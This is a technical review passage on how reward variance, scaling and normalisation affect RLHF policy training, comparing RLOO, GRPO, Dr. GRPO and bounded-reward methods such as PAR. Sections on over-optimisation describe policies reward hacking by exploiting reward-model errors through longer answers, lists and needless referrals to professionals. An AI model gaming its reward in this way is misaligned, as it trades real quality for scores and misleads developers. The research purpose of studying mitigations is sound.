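They then trained policies with RLOO, using β = 0.05 and two sampled responses per prompt. After one epoch, ranking the six reward models by variance gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the policy's reward from each model had increased. The gold reward rose much more slowly with the low-variance model than with most of the less accurate ones. The published rank correlations imply that the low-variance model came fifth of six after that epoch, ahead of the model trained only on UltraFeedback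 responses.

The table gives the correlations across the six reward models in this experiment and in four variations with a 1-billion-parameter policy. "Proxy" means the reward used in training, and the last column uses the average of variance and accuracy.

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Accuracy on the policy's responses and gold gain | Combined measure and gold gain |
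|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 1B, different gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 1B, different normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance clearly correlates with gains in the proxy reward, but part of that correlation is automatic because both are measured in the same normalised units. If two policies each improve by one standard deviation of their rewards within a prompt, the proxy gain is 0.79 for the first reward model in the table and 0.33 for the low-variance one. The gold gain doesn't have this problem, and its correlation with variance was much weaker in the four variations. With only six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the correlation between variance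 and gold gain did so only in the first setting.

The comparison with accuracy also depends heavily on one reward model, the artificial one with low variance. The five trained models fall in the same order by accuracy on the policy's own responses as by variance, so the two measures predict different rankings only when the artificial model is included. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that including it affects the correlation for accuracy, and that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models.

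In all five settings, the combined measure predicted the gold gain better than variance alone did. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), which builds on this work, therefore overstates the evidence when it says the work established that variance matters more than accuracy.

#### When the proxy beat the gold reward

In the first couple of epochs, training on some of the trained reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The gold model's variance was 0.256, so it separated the policy's responses less than any of the five trained models did. The lead was larger when the policy had first been fine-tuned on the reward models' training data.

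The proxies' early advantage didn't last with longer training. The gold reward levelled off earlier under them, and in some cases it could fall because of over-optimisation. A developer with only enough compute for a short run might therefore do better with the less accurate reward model, while a longer run favours the accurate one.

The policy trained on a perfectly accurate reward model also reached any given gold reward with much less KL divergence from its starting point. Reward variance therefore helps most when training time is limited, and accuracy helps most when KL divergence must be kept small.

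### Public reward models and other policies

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tested whether different policies need different reward models. They trained six policies of about 1 or 3 billion parameters for two epochs with each of four public reward models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. The table shows the gain in gold reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the top row.

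| Policy | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

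Each of the three smaller policies had a different best teacher, as the theorem allows. But the Pythia 1B result is close to a tie, since 0.176 and 0.173 have standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.009. RM-Tulu-V2-8B clearly won on Llama-3.2 1B, but its lead disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with GRPO, a similar algorithm that also rescales rewards within each group of responses.

The results for the larger policies support the theorem less. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the best teacher for all three, although its lead on the Instruct model is within the error. It also has the highest RewardBench score, so choosing by the leaderboard would have worked well for these policies. The theorem proves that the best reward model can depend on the policy, but these results don't show that this dependence is often large enough to matter.

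Of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and every policy gained the most proxy reward from it. However, it was also the least accurate, and it produced the smallest gain in gold reward for the four policies without instruction tuning. The policies learned quickly from it, but much of what they learned didn't improve their responses.

### Multiplying every reward by ten

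If low variance slows training, a developer could simply multiply every reward by ten, which multiplies the variance by 100. In the two-response example, the gradient becomes

q(1 − q)(10d − βΔ) = 10 · q(1 − q)(d − (β/10)Δ).

On the right-hand side, the factor of 10 in front of the brackets makes every step ten times larger, as a higher learning rate would. The β/10 inside the brackets weakens the KL penalty, as described earlier. A developer who wants only the larger steps can also multiply β by ten, or leave the rewards unchanged and raise the learning rate.

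Scaling up the rewards also scales up the gradient, but the Adam optimiser, which Razin and colleagues used, largely cancels this effect. The main remaining effect is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the rewards. In the theorems, which assume plain gradient steps and a fixed range for the rewards, scale directly affects the speed of training.

If rewards are too small by the same factor everywhere, as with the gaps from the squared loss at a 75% majority, multiplying them by a constant fully corrects them. Other causes of low variance are harder to correct. For example, the artificial low-variance model has normal gaps on half the prompts and gaps a thousand times too small on the other half. Multiplying its rewards by 1,000 would restore the small gaps but make the normal ones a thousand times too large.

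Multiplying the rewards also doesn't reduce sampling noise relative to the average gradient. RLOO with two responses compares their rewards, so it learns nothing from a prompt if both responses are the same. In the two-response example, the samples differ half the time when q = 0.5, but only 2% of the time when q = 0.99. Larger rewards increase the gradient when the samples differ, but not how often they differ. The ratio of the gradient's average to its standard deviation is 1 at q = 0.5 and 0.14 at q = 0.99, whatever the gap between the rewards. Raising the ratio from 0.14 back to 1 takes about 50 times as many samples.

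Razin and colleagues distrust this remedy mainly because of noise, and in their preliminary experiments, scaling the rewards didn't change the trends they had observed. They suggest combining better scaling methods with more samples per prompt, or training the reward model with a larger margin, though they didn't test the margin. A larger margin would widen the gaps, but as the Llama 2 results showed, it widens some far more than others.

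### Learning fast from a wrong reward

Reward variance measures how strongly a reward model distinguishes between a policy's responses, but those distinctions may be wrong. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) studies a different variance, the disagreement between reward models trained with identical settings. On public datasets, such models gave the same response widely different scores. Part of the reward variance over a policy's responses may therefore come from chance differences between training runs, and the policy will learn from that part as readily as from the rest. The paper proposes a more cautious form of policy optimisation that accounts for the uncertainty of each reward.

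Averaging several reward models also reduces the accidental part. Suppose each model's rewards have a variance of 1 over a policy's responses, of which 0.4 would differ in another training run. The average of four such models has a variance of 0.7, of which the models share 0.6, or 86%, compared with 60% for a single model. Training would be slightly slower but would follow a more reliable signal, unless the models make the same mistakes. Razin and colleagues also favour combining reward models, but because several models are less likely than one to give all of a policy's responses nearly the same reward.

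High reward variance can also make training unstable, as *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues in a theoretical remark about PPO. Early in training, PPO predicts rewards poorly, so most of the variance in the rewards passes into the advantages it computes for each token. Updates then become more sensitive to the KL penalty and to PPO's limit on the size of each policy change. Raising the variance therefore increases the noise in the updates as well as the size of the average gradient, which Razin and colleagues study.

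The remark's formula doesn't support its further claim that the problem is worse for earlier tokens. The formula multiplies the reward variance by a discount factor slightly below 1, raised to a power that grows with the number of tokens still to come, so the result is smallest for the earliest tokens.

Low variance may also be correct. If a policy's responses to a prompt are all about equally good, a good reward model should give them nearly equal rewards, and the policy has little to learn from that prompt. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes what can happen when training magnifies such small differences. Two widely used reward models for images, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give very similar scores to different images made from the same prompt. Some algorithms subtract the prompt's mean score from each score and divide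 by the standard deviation. This turns scores of 0.281 and 0.279 into +1 and −1, the same values it would give for 0.9 and 0.1. The paper argues that the image model then trains mostly on trivial differences, and that its scores keep rising while the real quality of its images falls.

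## Rescaling rewards before policy training

The division that causes trouble for those image models is one of several ways to rescale rewards before policy training. If a developer rescales the rewards, the scale set by the loss may no longer matter.

Suppose a batch contains two prompts with two responses each. The rewards are 0 and 1 for prompt A, and 0 and 10 for prompt B. Standardising means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The other two procedures in the table subtract the lower-scoring response's reward and then apply a sigmoid or its logarithm.

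| Procedure | Gap on prompt A | Gap on prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| Standardise over the batch | 0.24 | 2.38 |
| Standardise within each prompt | 2 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Batch standardisation keeps the second gap ten times as large as the first. Standardising within each prompt makes the two gaps equal. The two curves shrink the large gap more than the small one.

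### One scale for the whole batch

Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model on the starting model's responses to keep its scale the same across retrainings. In some runs, they kept collecting labels while the policy was learning and retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting with a new random final layer. The two normalisation constants were fixed between retrainings, so normalising was equivalent to choosing β.

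Other implementations recompute the mean and standard deviation from each batch of the policy's own responses, which *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) recommends as a way to steady the gradients. The effective KL penalty then changes during training. If s is the batch standard deviation, the policy maximises the average of

r/s − β · log(π/π₀) = (1/s) · (r − sβ · log(π/π₀)),

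so the KL coefficient, in the reward model's own units, is sβ. If the policy's responses become more alike and s falls from 4 to 1, the coefficient falls to a quarter of its former value, although nobody has touched β.

The batch standard deviation also includes differences in reward between prompts, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 20 to both rewards on prompt B changes no preference, but it raises the standard deviation from 4.2 to 12.8 and shrinks the two standardised gaps to 0.08 and 0.78.

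Meta also standardised rewards in Llama 2's PPO rounds, which it called whitening, to stabilise training and keep the rewards in proportion to the KL penalty. Whitening removes any increase in overall scale from the margin term but keeps the split between high and low scores.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to rescale and clip rewards, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, mainly on Chinese data. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference. Subtracting the mean as well, and clipping the result to between −δ and δ, made training more stable. Looser limits let the policy change more and earn higher rewards, but higher rewards did not mean better answers in human evaluation. Even δ = 0.3 seemed only to delay the point at which the policy fell into a few high-scoring patterns.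 They recommend PPO-max, which normalises and clips rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, then adds a KL penalty. They found the penalty critical for long runs.

Tight clipping discards a lot of information about the rewards. If the standardised rewards are normally distributed, clipping with δ = 0.3 sets about three quarters of them to one of the two limits. In the example, the standardised rewards on prompt A are −0.65 and −0.42, so both become −0.3. The gap between them disappears only because the gap on prompt B is larger.

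Zheng and colleagues also report that their reward models gained little accuracy after 200 training steps, about a fifth of an epoch, yet PPO worked poorly when they started it from the 200-step model. One possible explanation is that the reward gaps were still growing unevenly after the ranking had settled, but the researchers didn't measure them.

### One scale for each prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero, standardises within each prompt. It samples a group of G responses and gives each one the advantage

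(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The group mean replaces the separate network that PPO trains to predict rewards. The KL penalty, where developers use one, stays outside the division.

If a group contains only two different rewards, the gap between them cancels, and the advantages depend only on how many responses received the higher one. This changes where training ends. In the last section's two-response example, the reward raises the log-odds at a rate of q(1 − q)d and the KL penalty lowers them at q(1 − q)βΔ, where q is the probability of the better response. In a large group the standard deviation is d√(q(1 − q)), so dividing the rewards by it changes the first rate to √(q(1 − q)), which doesn't contain d. As q approaches 1, the KL penalty's effect shrinks faster than the reward's. If the two responses started out equally likely and β is below about 1.5, the penalty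 never balances the reward, and the policy ends up giving only the better response.

Small groups soften this effect, because a group of identical responses produces no reward gradient. With G = 8 and β = 0.5, the policy settles at odds of about 190 to 1, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10. Without the division, the odds would be 1.2 to 1 for the small gap and about 500 million to 1 for the large one. So with two responses, the preference-learning loss affects the policy only through which response the reward model ranks higher.

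With three or more responses, normalising the rewards preserves their relative spacing. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while rewards of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. Multiplying either set by a positive constant doesn't change the normalised rewards, but the middle response gets a much lower normalised reward in the second set than in the first.

How much the losses still differ after standardisation depends on how one-sided the preferences are. Suppose judges prefer response X to Y by 3 to 1 and Y to Z by 9 to 1, and the dataset compares all three pairs equally often. The logistic loss puts X and Z 3.30 apart, and the squared loss puts them 1.05 apart. Standardisation makes the rewards practically the same: 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34 under the logistic loss, and 1.09, 0.23 and −1.32 under the squared loss. If judges prefer Y to Z by 99 to 1 instead, the standardised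 gap between X and Y is 0.45 under the logistic loss and 0.70 under the squared loss. The gap is smaller under the logistic loss because that loss puts Y and Z much further apart, which raises the standard deviation that every reward is divided by.

Equal scales make chance differences between equally good responses count as much as real ones, as with the image models. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can also make gradients unstable.

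### The case for dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, recommend not dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards. When a program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this division gives more weight to questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves, because their reward variance is low. They call this a difficulty bias. Standardising over a batch avoids it, because every question has the same divisor. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), only subtracts the mean. It also removes GRPO's division by response length, which penalised long wrong answers less than short ones, so comparing Dr. GRPO with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

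Subtracting the group's mean reward is close to RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for a group of G responses, subtracting the full group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. They note that the learning rate absorbs this constant, but that is true only without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty and groups of two, the constant halves the reward term, which has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient β.

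For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick also calculate the exact update from a group of G answers, k of which are right. Under GRPO, the update is a vector pointing from the wrong answers towards the right ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the same vector is multiplied by the square of the standard deviation. The table gives both multipliers for a group of eight.

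| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer in GRPO | Update, GRPO | Update, no division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives almost decided prompts more weight than they would otherwise have, but still less than evenly split ones. The update from a group split 7–1 is two thirds as large as the update from an even split, and would be 44% as large without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, repeats a common description in which GRPO puts most emphasis on almost decided prompts. That holds for the one unusual response in a 7–1 group, which gets an advantage of 2.65, but not for the group as a whole. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that the division raises the share of gradient weight on the most extreme prompts from 13.9%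 to 24.7%.

The division doesn't correct the errors of a small sample either. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, when training discards groups with identical rewards, correct responses to hard prompts get too small an advantage on average, and correct responses to sufficiently easy prompts get too large a one. The proof covers advantages computed with and without the division.

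The case against the division is weaker when the rewards come from a reward model. A checker's 0 and 1 mean the same thing on every question, so there is no arbitrary scale to remove. If a reward model's gap between responses is 10 on one prompt and 1 on another, the larger gap may reflect a clearer preference, or it may reflect a feature that the network learned early or hidden states that lie far apart. The division removes the difference in scale whatever its cause. Leaving it out makes sense if the gaps are roughly calibrated. If they aren't, dividing may do less harm, provided that few prompts have responses of nearly equal quality. Liu and colleagues don't test this choice. They also set β to zero, arguing that a policy can drift out of the range where a reward model is reliable but not out of a checker's, so their setting has no interaction with the KL penalty.

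### Turning rewards into probabilities

A reward can also pass through a curve before it reaches the policy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from a statement of what the policy should do. Call a response good if a judge would prefer it to some reference response to the same prompt. The ideal policy, they propose, writes what the starting model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, its probability for a response is proportional to

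π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β),

where the exponent lets the developer choose how strongly to favour good responses. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(u/β) for whatever reward u it maximises. The two match if u = log P(good). Under Bradley-Terry, P(good) is σ(r − r_ref), with r_ref the reward of the reference, so the policy should maximise

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

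Subtracting the reference is essential here because adding a constant to a prompt's rewards moves them to a different part of the log-sigmoid curve, even though it makes no difference to the usual objective. In an ablation, subtraction alone had no effect, as expected from the theory, and the log-sigmoid without subtraction did worse than the raw reward.

The raw reward, the log-sigmoid and the plain sigmoid are three functions of one quantity, the probability that the response beats the reference.

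| Probability of beating the reference | Centred reward (log-odds) | Log-sigmoid (log-probability) | Sigmoid (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | −0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.010 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

Below the reference, the log-sigmoid follows the raw reward closely. Above it, the curve flattens, and the transformed reward can rise by at most 0.69. Wang and colleagues compare two responses, which beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1 and with equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy produces the second response 10 times as often as the first under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as often under the transformed reward. At β = 0.05, the ratios would be about 10²⁰ and 1.2.

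Unlike standardisation, these curves make the policy more dependent on the scale set by the loss. The squared loss keeps reward gaps small, and the sigmoid is nearly straight over such a range, so it mostly just shrinks them. A model trained for a long time with the logistic loss may place many responses on the flat part of the sigmoid, where the policy has little to gain from a higher reward. The probability interpretation in the table also requires the gaps to be calibrated.

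The experiments used PPO to train a small version of PaLM 2 on Anthropic's public data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The researchers trained policies at many values of β and plotted win rates against KL divergence. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence, as judged by both PaLM 2 and a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. A smaller reward scale alone would only move a policy along the same curve, so this is good evidence that the shape of the transformation helps. Policies trained on raw rewards also relied more on two shortcuts that the reward models overrated, writing lists and telling users to consult a professional.

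#### Adding several rewards

Scale becomes a problem as soon as a developer adds the scores of two reward models. If helpfulness rewards typically differ by 5 between responses and harmlessness rewards by 0.5, harmlessness hardly affects the sum. This difference in scale may exist only because the two models were trained for different lengths of time. Standardising each set of rewards gives them equal spread, but not necessarily the right relative importance. Instead of adding the scores, Llama 2 used the safety score for risky prompts and for responses that scored low on safety, and the helpfulness score for the rest.

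After the log-sigmoid transformation, each reward is the log-probability that the response is good in one respect. Their sum is the log-probability that it is good in every respect, provided that the judgements are independent given the prompt and response. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw log-odds have the same sum, 4.39, but their probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45, a ratio of 1.8 to 1 in favour of the balanced response. If both reward models' gaps between response and reference were twice as large as they should be, the ratio would be 2.4 to 1, so a moderate error of scale does limited harm in this example.

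Wang and colleagues compared this method with weighted sums of the raw rewards, reporting results for the best-performing weights. The transformed sum produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both properties. It also did better in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses, where transforming or rescaling rewards can change which response is picked only if several rewards are summed. The improvement in best-of-n sampling and at low KL divergence suggests that how rewards are combined matters even when the policy has had little chance to exploit errors.

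### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the plain sigmoid. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples M responses from the starting model as references and gives the policy the reward

(1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m).

This reward is the reward model's estimate of how often the response would beat one from the starting model. Azar and colleagues derived the same kind of reward, a win probability, in a different way. Fu and colleagues want a bounded reward because PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. They also want the reward to rise quickly at first and then level off. The sigmoid does this because it is steepest at zero, and the policy starts near zero if the reference responses come from the same starting model.

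The supporting theory is weaker than the idea. One theorem bounds the variance of the policy's total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards, but the experiments use γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. According to another, the sigmoid gives the lowest gradient variance of any increasing function with values between 0 and 1, but a sigmoid multiplied by 0.01 is also such a function and gives a lower variance.

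In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback, using a reward model with about 70% accuracy and a β of 0.005. They compared PAR with plain PPO and seven other remedies. The table covers the remedies that transform the reward after the reward model has been trained. It gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

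| Reward given to the policy | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised with running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

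The other three remedies change the reward model itself. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave 60.7%. Separating length from quality gave 0%, as did penalising squared rewards during training.

PAR did best, but its lead over min-max rescaling is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment, which is less than the "at least 5 percentage points" claimed in the paper. Min-max rescaling and standardisation are both linear, yet the min-max policy won 67% of comparisons and the standardised one almost none. Linear rescaling doesn't change the shape of the reward distribution, so the difference probably comes from the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. If rewards run from −6 to 6 with a standard deviation of 2, min-max rescaling divides them by 12 and standardisation by 2, so the penalty is relatively six times as strong under min-max rescaling. With β as low as 0.005,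 much of the benefit in this table may come from making the rewards smaller, and a developer could get the same effect by raising β.

One comparison does separate the two effects. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw rewards also reduced over-optimisation. The resulting policy earned about the same reward as PAR's but had a lower win rate, so the shape of PAR's curve seems to help too.

The same table seems to contradict the good results that Wang and colleagues had with the log-sigmoid. Tuning may partly explain this, because they tuned β for their method, while Fu and colleagues list only one value for all of theirs. The reference point may also matter. The sigmoid and the log-sigmoid have nearly the same slope far above the reference, but PAR applies the sigmoid relative to typical responses of the starting model, while the log-sigmoid is applied relative to the 85th percentile. The log-sigmoid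 therefore flattens out at a higher reward, which gives the policy more incentive to keep increasing the reward into the range where the reward model is wrong.

A single reference response worked about as well as ten. The sigmoid did much worse without one, as in the ablation by Wang and colleagues.

#### Late in training

In the first epoch, the policy trained on raw rewards began to deteriorate once its reward reached about 6. For the methods that transform rewards, the reward model's predicted win rate against the starting model matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts at first, but became unreliable above about 80%. In the second epoch, win rates fell for min-max rescaling and the averaged reward model but stayed high for PAR. Fu and colleagues reasonably conclude from these curves that PAR delays over-optimisation and leaves more time to stop training.

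In further runs, the benefit depended on the policy and the algorithm. On Anthropic's dialogue data, PAR kept Llama3.1-8B from collapsing under PPO but made little difference to Qwen3-4B-Base. Under A2C, which lacks PPO's limit on policy changes, Gemma2-2B's win rate fell to 0.40 with raw rewards but stayed near 0.74 with PAR.

Under GRPO, PAR's effect was small and not always positive. Llama3.1-8B ended at 0.52 on raw rewards and 0.62 with PAR, both below DPO's 0.74. Qwen3-4B-Base ended at 0.84 on raw rewards and 0.81 with PAR. According to the main text, GRPO is stable because of its normalisation and shows no reward hacking, but the Llama run in the appendix does show reward hacking.

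Bounding the reward has less effect in GRPO because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose three responses score 6, 7 and 8 above the reference. PAR's sigmoid turns these into 0.9975, 0.9991 and 0.9997, which are almost equal, as intended. Standardising within the group then turns them into −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for the raw rewards. The division restores nearly all of the difference that the sigmoid removed. A developer who wants the ceiling to work can use it with an algorithm that only subtracts the mean.

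### Do bounded rewards discard real differences?

Bounding rewards keeps the ranking of responses, but it can remove most of the incentive to turn a good response into an excellent one. In the example of the two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the rewards differ by 2.31, so Bradley-Terry implies that 91% of judges would prefer the second response in a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues argue that a person would see little difference between the two if the reference is already good. But if the reward model is right, the transformation almost ignores a preference on which most people agree.

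There are two replies. First, people can agree that one response is better even when the difference is unimportant, as the earlier example of a typing error showed. Second, the reward model is probably inaccurate so far above the reference. It learned from comparisons between ordinary responses, and Fu and colleagues found its predictions unreliable well before 99%. The second reply is stronger, but it applies less to a more accurate reward model, which would stay reliable further above the reference. A fixed ceiling would then discard more of what the model had learned.

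Raising the reference as the policy improves would restore the sigmoid's slope at the policy's current rewards, but it could also lead to over-optimisation. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid with its midpoint 3 above the references, so that it rewarded mainly the best responses. The policy improved more slowly at first and over-optimised later. A moving reference would avoid the slow start, but it would keep pushing the policy towards higher rewards, so it would need new preference data on the policy's current responses.

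### What current training does with the scale

The question of how to rescale rewards doesn't arise in much current reinforcement learning, because the rewards don't come from preferences. Liu and colleagues observe that developers of reasoning models typically use rule-based checkers, and Bay and Yearick describe GRPO as the main algorithm for this kind of training. With a checker there is no preference loss, and the reward scale is 0 to 1.

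When a reward model supplies the scores, the training algorithm determines how much the model's scale affects the policy. For Llama 3, Meta used a reward model to select responses and trained the policy with DPO, so only the ranking of the responses mattered. GRPO preserves the relative spacing of the rewards within each prompt but not their scale. RLOO and Dr. GRPO preserve both, so a developer who uses either with a KL penalty has to set the penalty coefficient β to suit the reward model's scale.

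*What Broke & Why* presents Dr. GRPO, RLOO and DAPO as tools to choose from. DAPO keeps GRPO's division but discards groups in which every response has the same reward. This filter works well with a checker, since Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on their mathematics problems would be unanimous. Reward models almost never give two different responses exactly the same score, so the filter would keep groups of equally good responses whose scores differ only by noise. To discard those groups, a developer would need to set a minimum spread in scores, and the right minimum depends on the reward model's scale.
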